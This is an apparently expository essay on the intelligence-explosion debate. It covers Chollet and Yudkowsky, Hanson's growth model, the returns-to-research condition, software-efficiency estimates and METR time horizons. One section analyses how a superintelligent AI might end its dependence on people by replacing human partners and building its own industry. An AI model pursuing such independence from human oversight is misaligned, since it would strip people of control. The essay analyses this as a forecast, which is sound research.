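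This refutes the claim that a machine could never have what a person has, but it does not answer More's point about delay. A robot in a real laboratory still has to wait for chemical reactions. A simulated laboratory can run faster, but its results depend on what the programmers already know about chemistry, so they may be wrong in the cases a researcher most needs to test.

Later AI systems partly support Heylighen's argument. Language models trained mostly on text learned to write programs and prove theorems without having a body, which counts against his emphasis on senses and muscles. But they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they also show how much a machine's abilities can depend on the culture around it.

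Hanson, who contributed to the same discussion, thought the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He argued that average IQ scores already rise over time and culture keeps developing, so society would eventually reach the same level without AI. Chalmers objected that Hanson had ignored how long this would take. At three IQ points a decade, people would gain 90 points in 300 years, which is well short of the gap between a human and a mouse. Economic and cultural growth might be more powerful, but by Hanson's account an increase on that scale had previously taken about 100,000 years. If AI could achieve it within centuries, society might fall far behind even while developing in the same direction.

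### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

The software engineer François Chollet, who created the popular neural-network library Keras, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017. Yudkowsky answered nine days later in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. The reply quotes Chollet's essay at length. Yudkowsky said he was testing Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an explosion, so even a fully successful reply would leave open whether one will happen.

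Chollet wrote that general intelligence does not exist. He relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no problem-solving method does better than chance across all possible problems. He concluded that humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses.

Yudkowsky replied with an old rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the estimated chance of heads is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). This is a half before the first toss and about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. Always predicting a 73 per cent chance of heads works best for a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time, but the rule does almost as well after a couple of hundred tosses, and it also adapts to a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time. Neither method would beat an even guess if every sequence of tosses were equally likely, and the theorem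 describes a patternless world of that kind. Yudkowsky was clearly right that the real world is full of patterns and that some minds can learn many more of them than others, which is why people can work on the Moon and octopuses cannot.

Chollet argued that minds, bodies and environments have to develop together, which is close to what Burkhead said about people and tools. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and he said that children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence. He compared improving a brain by itself to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which does not raise output if nothing else changes.

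Yudkowsky accepted that a mind needs some experience, but not that it needs much. He wrote that an AI might take three days to learn to control an octopus's body, and asked why that would matter. He pointed to AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly from a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed the human tradition of Go after playing against itself for three days.

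The example of Go shows that a machine can sometimes do without inherited knowledge. But the game has fixed rules, and a computer can play millions of games and know at once who won each one. A program cannot learn this way whether a drug is safe or a factory design is profitable. The example therefore applies more to mathematics and programming, where computers can check many answers quickly, than to most of the economy.

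Chollet argued that if brains determined success, people with the highest IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought impossible and take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are all much alike. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, so his career cannot show what such a brain would do. Similarly, the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets does not show that no species can reach the Moon.

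Yudkowsky's reply works against any attempt to infer a limit from the best humans. But the Moon landing also supports Chollet, because it required a civilisation as well as a better brain. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without rockets, which became possible only after many generations had accumulated mathematics, metalworking and money.

Chollet thought most human intelligence was stored outside the brain, in books, computers and institutions. He concluded that civilisation as a whole would create superhuman AI, and that a single AI could no more design a better one than a single person could. Yudkowsky answered that individual machines had already surpassed everything civilisation had achieved in chess and Go, and asked why designing AI should be different.

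He also described an online chess game in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves with the help of four chess masters. So a group can be much less intelligent than the sum of its members. But a chess team has to agree on one move at a time, which leaves little for specialists to do. The makers of an aeroplane can divide the work, so companies build things that even the best engineer could not build alone.

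Chollet also claimed that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster but could experiment only on computers. He guessed that they might make progress about fifty times faster, since they would choose smaller experiments that finished sooner. For that to happen, everything other than thinking would have to take less than 2 per cent of the time that research takes now, so the researchers would have to avoid most of their present waiting. Even if he guessed too high, Chollet's claim seems wrong, because a much smaller speedup would still show that brains had been holding research back.

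Chollet's last argument was that self-improving systems are nothing new. Better factory robots make better factory robots, larger empires can conquer more territory, and richer investors can earn more. He wrote that in practice, obstacles and diminishing returns limit such systems to roughly linear progress or an S-shaped curve. Yudkowsky replied that the history of the world economy refutes this, and he is right, at least if the claim is meant as a general rule. Investing is also an odd example, since money that earns a steady return grows exponentially.

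Chollet's argument about science was stronger. He argued that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century, despite far greater resources. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent progress had been linear, but blamed human bureaucracies, which he did not expect to hinder a single unified machine. He gave no measurements to support this. Whether progress is linear also depends on the unit of measurement. An economy that doubles every 25 years grows exponentially in dollars but linearly in doublings.

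Yudkowsky also argued that intelligent agents look for ways around the obstacles Chollet described, which is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in the year 1200. He added that a feedback loop can be limited and still be dangerous. A nuclear explosion does not last forever, but its chain reaction is much faster than the growth of an empire, and the slow growth of empires is not evidence about how fast a bomb explodes.

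### What Chollet says now

Chollet still lists the essay on his website, where he comments that belief in an intelligence explosion comes from a "profound misunderstanding" of intelligence and of self-improving systems. He also keeps his 2012 essay, *The Singularity Is Not Coming*. But he now says his main interests include algorithms capable of "autonomous abstraction (i.e. general intelligence)", although in 2017 he denied that general intelligence existed. These views are consistent if he used "general intelligence" in 2017 to mean a mind that could solve every possible problem, and now uses it to mean one that adapts to many unfamiliar problems. That would bring him close to Yudkowsky's answer.

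Chollet's recent work depends on this kind of adaptability. He co-founded Ndea, an AI company, and ARC Prize, which tests how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison reposted, Chollet called the first ARC test the most basic possible assessment of this ability. He said that a system that failed it had almost no capacity to deal with the unfamiliar, while one that passed had at least some.

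Chollet accepts that machines can help to improve themselves. In a podcast interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but said that it does not usually lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. According to a machine-written summary of a later interview, published by Summify, Ndea's approach prioritizes recursive self-improvement and aims to take people out of the loop. The summary is weak evidence of his exact views, but it fits what he said on the podcast. If it is right, he expects people to stop being a bottleneck, and his case against an explosion has to depend on other bottlenecks.

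### Whether the dependence would last

More, Benford, Heylighen and Chollet all gave good reasons to think that a new superintelligence would depend on society, but none of them showed that this dependence would last. The English colonies in North America relied on Britain for most of their manufactured goods, but by the end of the nineteenth century the United States produced more than Britain did. The example offers some support to both sides, since it shows that dependence can end, but the change took more than two hundred years.

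A machine might become independent faster in some respects than in others. It could copy much of society's recorded knowledge almost at once and earn money by selling its work. As machines took over more jobs, it could replace its slower human partners, which would remove one of the delays More described. Experiments would still take time, though a richer machine could run more of them in parallel. Mines, power stations and chip factories would probably take longest to replace, since each depends on equipment from many other industries.

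Yudkowsky argued that a machine that could work out which proteins would fold into any shape it wanted could design its own biology, and would no longer need most of what the human economy produces. Researchers have made great progress on this problem since 2017, and programs now design useful new proteins. But laboratories still have to make and test them, and a protein that binds to a virus is very far from a self-sufficient industry. The machine would have to be able to design whole systems of molecular machinery before it could do without suppliers.

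Even if Heylighen and Chollet are right that high intelligence requires a society, that society might consist of machines, which could also end the dependence on people. People can match a fast AI by sharing out the work, as More pointed out, but AIs can share out work too. Chan and colleagues estimated that a single developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, comparable to the lower end of Sandberg's population range.

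A million copies of one mind would not be as useful as a million different people, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r, averaging the judgments of n copies is as accurate as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judgments. With r at 0.5, ten copies are equivalent to fewer than two independent judges, and a million are equivalent to about two. Developers could reduce the problem by training the copies differently. It also matters less when the copies divide a job into parts and check the results, as programmers do, than when they all judge the same uncertain question.

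It is also unclear how well large groups of machines can cooperate. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports an argument by the technology writer Ramez Naam that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. Yudkowsky expected machines to cooperate better than people because they could exchange information much faster than speech allows. Faster communication would ease the difficulty Kasparov's opponents had in pooling their ideas, but it would not help a group whose members all had the same wrong idea.

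If machines did learn to specialise, correct one another and maintain their own factories, they would have the kind of society that Heylighen and Chollet consider necessary. Some parts of it would still slow down the rest, as Chollet says happens in every system, but both the slow parts and the parts they delayed would be machines.

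## Does improvement get harder faster than the improvers get better?

Researchers, whether people, machines or both, use up the easy discoveries as they go. Runaway improvement can happen only if their growing ability more than makes up for the harder problems that remain. Hanson made this his main objection to Vinge in 1998, and economists have since turned it into a condition they can compare with data.

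### Easy gains come first

Hanson thought some people took from Vinge the picture of an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1 per cent smarter, taking less time at each step. This picture, like Yudkowsky's calculation, assumes that each step is as hard as the last. Hanson thought each further 1 per cent would usually be harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and although students also learn how to learn, further schooling eventually adds less value. Factory workers get faster with practice, but their rate of improvement falls.

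His most relevant example was computer chips. For decades computers had made engineers much "smarter", yet Moore's law had not sped up, because the design tasks had become harder too.

Hanson also argued that a one-off gain in speed gives a one-off jump in output. An economy worth 100 that grows by 3 per cent a year will be worth 134 after ten years. If faster computers raise its output by 10 per cent at the start, it will be worth 148 instead, but it will still be growing by 3 per cent a year. To raise the growth rate for good, faster thinking would have to keep producing gains in speed. Vinge and Yudkowsky expected it to do so, so Hanson's argument weakens versions of their view that rely on a one-off gain more than it weakens the view itself.

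In September 1998, in a list post in Finney and colleagues, Hanson applied the same test to Yudkowsky's calculation of ever shorter doubling times. If chip progress depended on the total amount of thinking in the world, it should have sped up as the human population tripled after 1930, but it had not. If it depended only on the number of chip researchers, hiring twice as many next year should halve the doubling time, and Hanson did not expect that either. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the calculation as an illustration, and that nothing justified an eighteen-month doubling that went on forever. He still insisted that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone, but he did not estimate how strongly. He said that with a computer as powerful as a brain and a Manhattan Project to help him, he could produce superhuman scientific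 ability within five years.

Hanson had also pointed out that progress sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years even though brains got no faster, while a century of faster and faster machines had hardly sped it up. Finney answered that the world perhaps still had too little computing power to matter. Nobody could settle this in 1998, because machines then did almost none of the research.

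### What fast growth would require

A few months earlier, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) had worked out what it would take for the whole economy to grow extremely fast. He used "capital" for anything that helps make things people want, including skills and knowledge. Capital can also make more capital, and growth depends on how much of it people set aside for this and the return it earns. He set out his model in these equations.

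- r = p + a·g. Investors demand a return r that covers their impatience p (about 3 per cent a year) plus the growth g in consumption per person, multiplied by their aversion to risk a (about 1).
- r = i·T. The investor receives only a fraction i of a project's total return T, because other people copy the idea or benefit in some other way.
- g + n = s·T. Total growth, including population growth n, equals the share s of capital that goes into making more capital, multiplied by the return.
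- T = T(s). Investors fund the best projects first, so the return on the worst project they fund falls as s rises. The technology of the time determines how good the projects are.

Eliminating r and g gives T(s) = (p − a·n)/(i − a·s). The left side is the return technology offers, and the right side is the return investors require. The denominator shrinks to zero as s approaches i/a, and growth then has no upper limit. Hanson assumed, "somewhat arbitrarily", that i was 50 per cent. The first row below uses his figures for 1995, and the other rows raise only s.

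| Share of capital making more capital (s) | Total return (T) | Growth per person (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 10% | 2% |
| 40% | 16% | 5% |
| 45% | 32% | 13% |
| 49% | 160% | 77% |

The model therefore has a slow mode and a fast mode. In the slow mode, human impatience largely determines the market return, and better technology mainly leads people to invest a larger share. In the fast mode, people are already investing nearly as much as they can, so the growth rate depends on what technology makes possible.

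Reaching the fast mode is difficult because T is the return on the *worst* project that anyone funds. A technology that makes a few projects hugely profitable is not enough, since companies race to be first and spend most of the extra profit on the race. Hanson gave the example of Microsoft. Its control of PC operating systems was very valuable, but its rivals had all competed for the same control. Making one ingredient cheap doesn't help much either. If power stations produced electricity for almost nothing, consumers would still pay most of their current bills, because most of the price covers delivery. To cause explosive growth, a technology would have to improve nearly every kind of capital at once.

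Hanson estimated that the ratio s/i had risen from 34 per cent in 1825 to 50 per cent in 1905 and 68 per cent in 1995. A straight line through these points reaches 100 per cent around 2150. Bostrom objected that three points were very few, and that people might have saved more simply because wars, plagues and greedy monarchs threatened their savings less. Hanson accepted the criticism of his data and said he did not expect the linear trend to continue.

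Bostrom also suggested that superintelligence combined with nanotechnology would be broad enough to meet Hanson's condition. This seems right in principle, because nearly every project uses human labour and would be improved by a machine that could do any human job. Hanson's model gives strong reason to doubt that a better chip or factory could cause a runaway, but only weak reason to doubt that such a machine could. Hanson was more sceptical than Bostrom that early breakthroughs would quickly lead to advanced ones, but his model does not address how fast this would happen.

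### The condition for a runaway

Most recent work starts from an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)·R^λ

A is the level of technology, for example how much useful work a program gets out of a given computer, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. R is research effort, which could be the number of researchers. The constant c sets the initial pace.

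The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up research. It is at most 1, and it is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work, which is commonly called "stepping on toes" (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025). With λ at 0.5, a laboratory needs four times the staff to double its pace. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, or "fishing out".

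Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c·R^λ/A^β. If research effort stays the same, growth slows as A rises. In the past, people kept technology growing at a steady rate by adding researchers.

Now suppose programs do the research. If a program becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many copies, so research effort doubles too. R is then proportional to A, and in suitable units R = A. The equation becomes dA/dt = c·A^(1−β+λ), and the growth rate becomes c·A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises only if λ is greater than β. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if β is greater, the growth rate falls even though programs do all the research.

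In the table below A starts at 1 and c is 0.5 a year.

| Year | λ − β = −0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 9 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | no value |

With a fairly small change in the exponent, the formula goes from slowing growth to diverging at year ten. But change could be enormous even without a runaway. In the first column, where improvement gets harder faster than the improvers get better, A still rises 32-fold in a decade.

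Economists often use the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research. The condition for a runaway is that this ratio exceeds 1. We can estimate the ratio from history. When technology grows at a steady rate, the growing effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. The returns to research are then the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, or the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of effort.

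The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a developer has to finish one system before using it to build the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord compares this to audio feedback. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time it takes to travel between them. A round of AI development may take months. Ord proves that if there is any minimum time per round, A cannot reach infinity by a finite date, however much it gains each time. This rules out the divergence at year ten, just as a fixed delay does in Yudkowsky's calculation. A can still grow faster than exponentially. If each round took three months and the rounds multiplied A by 2, 4, 8 and so on, two years of development would multiply A by about 69 billion.

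### When computing power or experiments run short

So far R has included only researchers, but researchers also need to test their ideas, which in AI takes computing power. Suppose research effort depends equally on the number of researchers and on the computing power E available for experiments, so that R = √(A·E). If E is fixed, R grows only with the square root of A, and the condition for a runaway becomes λ/2 > β, which means the returns to research would have to exceed 2 instead of 1.

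If each researcher needed a fixed amount of computing power, the limit would be stricter, because extra researchers would add nothing once the computers were fully used, and growth would slow down. But better software may also let researchers learn as much from smaller experiments. E, measured by how much researchers can learn from the experiments, then rises with A, and the original condition applies again.

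*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) tries to measure how easily researchers can replace computing power. One analysis of its data found that replacement was easy, while another found it almost impossible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by nine economists including Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that only about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. Experiments clearly matter a great deal, but the estimate does not show how well a much larger research staff could manage with the same number of them.

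Part of a system may also stop improving. Suppose a program has two necessary stages that each cost $50, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from $100 to $50.50, so the program becomes slightly less than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", because progress looks explosive until the unimproved stage dominates the cost. Some components also have a ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve at most twofold.

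Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. It can quickly clear the fruit within its reach, but further picking depends on someone building a taller robot. If the apples it picks help to build one, the fast picking may continue.

Another limit is that some improvements work well only in very large systems. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which ability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of the software and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 10, ability can never exceed 100, however good the software becomes. Progress does seem to have been faster at large scales than at small ones. But developers were building ever larger systems, so they had good reason to look for improvements that suited large systems. If computing power stopped growing, researchers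 might look for and find different improvements.

Better AI systems can also bring in more revenue, which can be used to buy more computing power and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop. It weakens the argument that shortages will limit improvement over several years, but not over a few months.

### Chalmers, Bostrom and Thorstad

Philosophers argued about this condition before most of these estimates existed. In his original article on the singularity, Chalmers relied on what he called a proportionality thesis: that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent better than its makers, the fiftieth will be about 117 times as good as the people who built the first. If each gain is instead a tenth smaller than the one before (10 per cent, then 9, then 8.1), no generation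 will be even three times as good as those people.

Chalmers thought the gains were more likely to grow than to shrink. He pointed out that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing helped to design the computer and the average person did not. But Turing worked at the very start of his field, when the most important ideas were still undiscovered. Equally clever people have worked on computers since, and few have had anything like his effect.

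In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined the rate at which a system's intelligence rises as the "optimization power" that people and machines apply to improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If recalcitrance is constant and the system supplies most of the optimization power itself, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, growth can be hyperbolic. In the research equation, recalcitrance is proportional to A^(β−1), so constant recalcitrance corresponds to a β of 1. Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human level. For example, a program might lack just one key insight, or it might suddenly gain access to far more computing power or to everything people have written.

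The philosopher David Thorstad attacked both arguments in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He thought they supported, at best, a short burst of rapid improvement, whereas the hypothesis requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are far beyond people. He argued that improvement would probably slow instead, because good ideas become harder to find, some part of the process usually holds back the rest, and chips will run into physical limits. He added that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only steady gains in performance, as in chess.

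Thorstad is right that one missing insight or one large library cannot sustain runaway improvement, since a machine can use each only once. His chess example is weaker because chess ratings measure the odds of winning. Each 100-point gain multiplies those odds by about the same factor, so a steady rise in rating can also be an exponential rise in them.

The more important reply is to Thorstad's claim that ideas get harder to find. If they do, β is greater than 0, but a runaway requires only that β be less than λ. The history of computer chips, which is part of his evidence for growing difficulty, is also a good example of how much this distinction matters.

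### What past research suggests

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors, compared research effort with results in many industries. It calculated that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Hanson had guessed correctly that the work was getting much harder. But an 18-fold increase is about four doublings, and transistors per chip doubled about 21 times over the same period. The returns to research were therefore around 5, well above the threshold of 1.

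Progress in chips did not run away, because chips were not doing the research. Better chips helped the engineers but did not increase their number. Even if chips had done the research, one with twice as many transistors would not necessarily have done twice as much. Still, the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find comes from a field where progress might have accelerated if its products had been able to improve themselves.

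For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his co-authors found that difficulty rises much faster, which implies returns of about a third. A loop with such low returns would slow down. Technology could still speed up if enough research effort came from outside the loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take about a 600-fold rise in research effort, or roughly a doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, AI raises effort ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human researchers. The estimate counts only thinking, so it is most doubtful in fields that depend on slow experiments.

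For AI, the important figure is the returns to software research. Most estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the industry, and Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They generally divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Software is more efficient when it needs less computing power to reach a given standard, such as a fixed score at recognising images.

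Ege Erdil and two colleagues at Epoch studied computer chess in 2024. In a 2025 Forethought study, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared several kinds of software, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden followed that year with an estimate based on computer vision. In an Epoch study, also from 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill analysed vision and language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate and collects the earlier ones.

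| Estimate | Software studied | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

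Most of the central values are a little above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1. The estimates are not independent, since they share some authors and data.

Tadepalli's figure shows how easily the answer changes with the growth rates used. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives 1.07. If research inputs instead tripled each year, which is the rate Cunningham and colleagues use when they include computing power, the ratio would be 0.84. Estimates of efficiency growth also vary, from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year.

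Tadepalli also argues that efficiency is not enough. The standard equation treats a large enough crowd of weak researchers as equal to a brilliant one, so it implies that enough first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In his model, AI systems must also take over new kinds of research task quickly enough, or the tasks left to humans will limit overall progress. He estimates the returns to taking over new tasks at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, so he expects efficiency to be the tighter constraint.

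Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. His model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments. Uncertainty about efficiency growth mattered more than uncertainty about all his other inputs combined, so better measurements of that growth would help most.

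A more direct method is to measure how long each improvement takes. In a public contest, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, found that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each 1 per cent gain took about 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold gain took only about 5,600 hours, or less than three years of one person's full-time work. But this average doesn't show whether later gains took longer than early ones, which we would need to know to forecast a runaway.

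### Whether the loop is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would speed up by itself if computing power and the number of human researchers stopped growing today. Their answer uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and depends on three numbers.

They assume that software efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, which makes the returns to research equal to 1. They estimate from Epoch's data that doubling a model's effective computing power, through more chips or better software, adds about 4.5 points to its score. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

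The third number is how much more productive research becomes, and there is very little evidence for it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is growth of about 9 per cent a point, below the threshold of 15 per cent. To reach the threshold, their productivity would have had to rise about ninefold.

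The authors think that the fourfold figure is very probably too high, and that even a correct figure for engineering would overstate the effect on research as a whole. A separate METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If productivity had merely doubled, the result would be about 4 per cent a point, far below the threshold.

But the threshold is uncertain too. The paper also lists an estimate that software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. If inputs still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent figure. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also expect each point to be worth more as systems improve, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

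Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Individual engineers could still have gained a lot. If coding makes up 40 per cent of the work and becomes four times as fast, the whole project is only about 1.4 times as fast.

Overall progress has been fast, and it has sped up. Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, estimated that the best score on its index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90 per cent faster than before. In September 2026 it put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the pace has been roughly steady since the speed-up. METR measures the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete half the time, based on how long they take people. According to Tadepalli, this length doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023. The best systems have now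 reached 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its results unreliable, so this measure cannot show whether progress has sped up again.

More spending could explain most of this. Cunningham and colleagues report that computing power for training has grown four- to fivefold a year, and software efficiency roughly threefold. By their conversion, the two together should add 16 to 18 points a year to Epoch's index, slightly more than it has gained. That leaves no obvious extra gain for a self-sustaining loop to explain, though AI may already have contributed to the improvement in software. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam also read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

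AI progress might also accelerate in only some abilities at first. Programs can check many improvements to code or mathematics, so AI could get much better at coding and mathematics while improving slowly at messier work. An index that combines many tests might then barely change.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the condition for accelerating progress with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to more than enough further improvement to offset the growing difficulty. The number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid while the number is still below 1. In the worked example above, the slowing and accelerating versions differ by only about a fifth after two years. Current estimates of software progress in a single year differ by more than that.

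## Can machines take over the skills of the people who develop them?

The calculations of runaway research all depend on the assumption that programs can do the research. If people still supply some essential skill, better machines will mainly make their developers more productive, as Burkhead and Sullivan expected, and will not outgrow them. Vinge took this possibility seriously, and in 1998 he described how the singularity might fail to happen because nobody learned to manage complicated software.

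### Murphy's Counterpoint

Vinge asked readers to imagine writing an essay in 2050 to explain why it had always been obvious that no machine would equal a human mind. He thought the most likely explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", his half-serious rule that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. In this scenario, every attempt at a large, complex system goes "down in flames". The millennium bug, which programmers were hurrying to fix when Vinge wrote, is only the first famous case of complex systems being "nibbled to death by rats". Analysts in 2050 conclude from the later disasters that the designers had tried to exceed a limit.

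The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had a similar worry. In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge, he described a "reverse Moore's Law", in which programs get slower and more bloated as processors get faster, using up the gain. He asked whether software is unwieldy only because people make mistakes or because the difficulty is intrinsic. A sufficiently careful machine could avoid people's mistakes, but it would still run into any intrinsic difficulty when writing software.

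Vinge admitted that his rule was "a bungle" as stated, because he hadn't said how to measure the effectiveness of software. Whether the rule is true depends on the measure. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of effective computing power adds about 4.5 points on Epoch's index, which is the logarithmic relation Vinge feared. But the index has lately risen by about 15 points a year, while the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has doubled about every four months, so each doubling of task length corresponds to about 5 points. Measured by task length, ability has grown almost in proportion to effective computing power, and the Counterpoint fails by that measure.

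Vinge expected some software disasters whichever way things went, so he proposed watching instead for a switch from deterministic engineering to "biological" methods. If that switch came, he thought the strongest systems might be best described in animal terms in ten or fifteen years. He thought people would accept animal unpredictability even where lives were at stake, since they had done so before, and gave the film dog Lassie as an example.

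Neural networks largely fit this description. Developers choose a network's general layout, its training data and a score to improve, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers to raise the score. Nobody programs the resulting skills directly, and researchers have to test a finished network to find out what it can do. But the training procedure is ordinary mathematics, and it runs on conventional software with the usual faults.

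*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, gives an example. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of the company's training jobs. The cause was a single obscure debugging setting, the kind of problem Vinge had in mind. An engineer gave the problem to Anthropic's model, Claude, which found the setting in about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. In April Claude also made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic sells Claude and chose these examples, but they suggest that at least some of the unwieldiness Lanier complained of comes from the limits of human patience and memory.

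Vinge's second sign was that the most effective research groups would no longer be short of scientists and engineers. For that to happen, machines would have to do most of what a scientist does. Researchers carry out tasks, such as writing code and running experiments. They also choose problems and judge results, and some run the organisation by setting priorities, allocating computers and deciding what to release. So far, AI systems have advanced much further at carrying out tasks than at the rest.

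### Carrying out tasks

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how much work a machine can do alone. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs an AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the system's success rate, which is lower for tasks that take people longer. The system's 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

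According to Anthropic, this horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR then estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the top of what METR could measure.

A system with a 12-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length, and the horizon is much shorter if the success rate has to be 80 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5 it drops from 4 hours 49 minutes to 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. For Opus 4.6 it drops from 12 hours to 70 minutes. The 80 per cent horizon therefore grew from one model to the next, but remained about a tenth as long as the 50 per cent horizon.

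The longest horizons are unreliable because the tests contain few tasks that long. METR's upper estimate for Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. If a test had only five tasks longer than 16 hours, one lucky success would raise the score on them by 20 percentage points. Once a system passes nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent.

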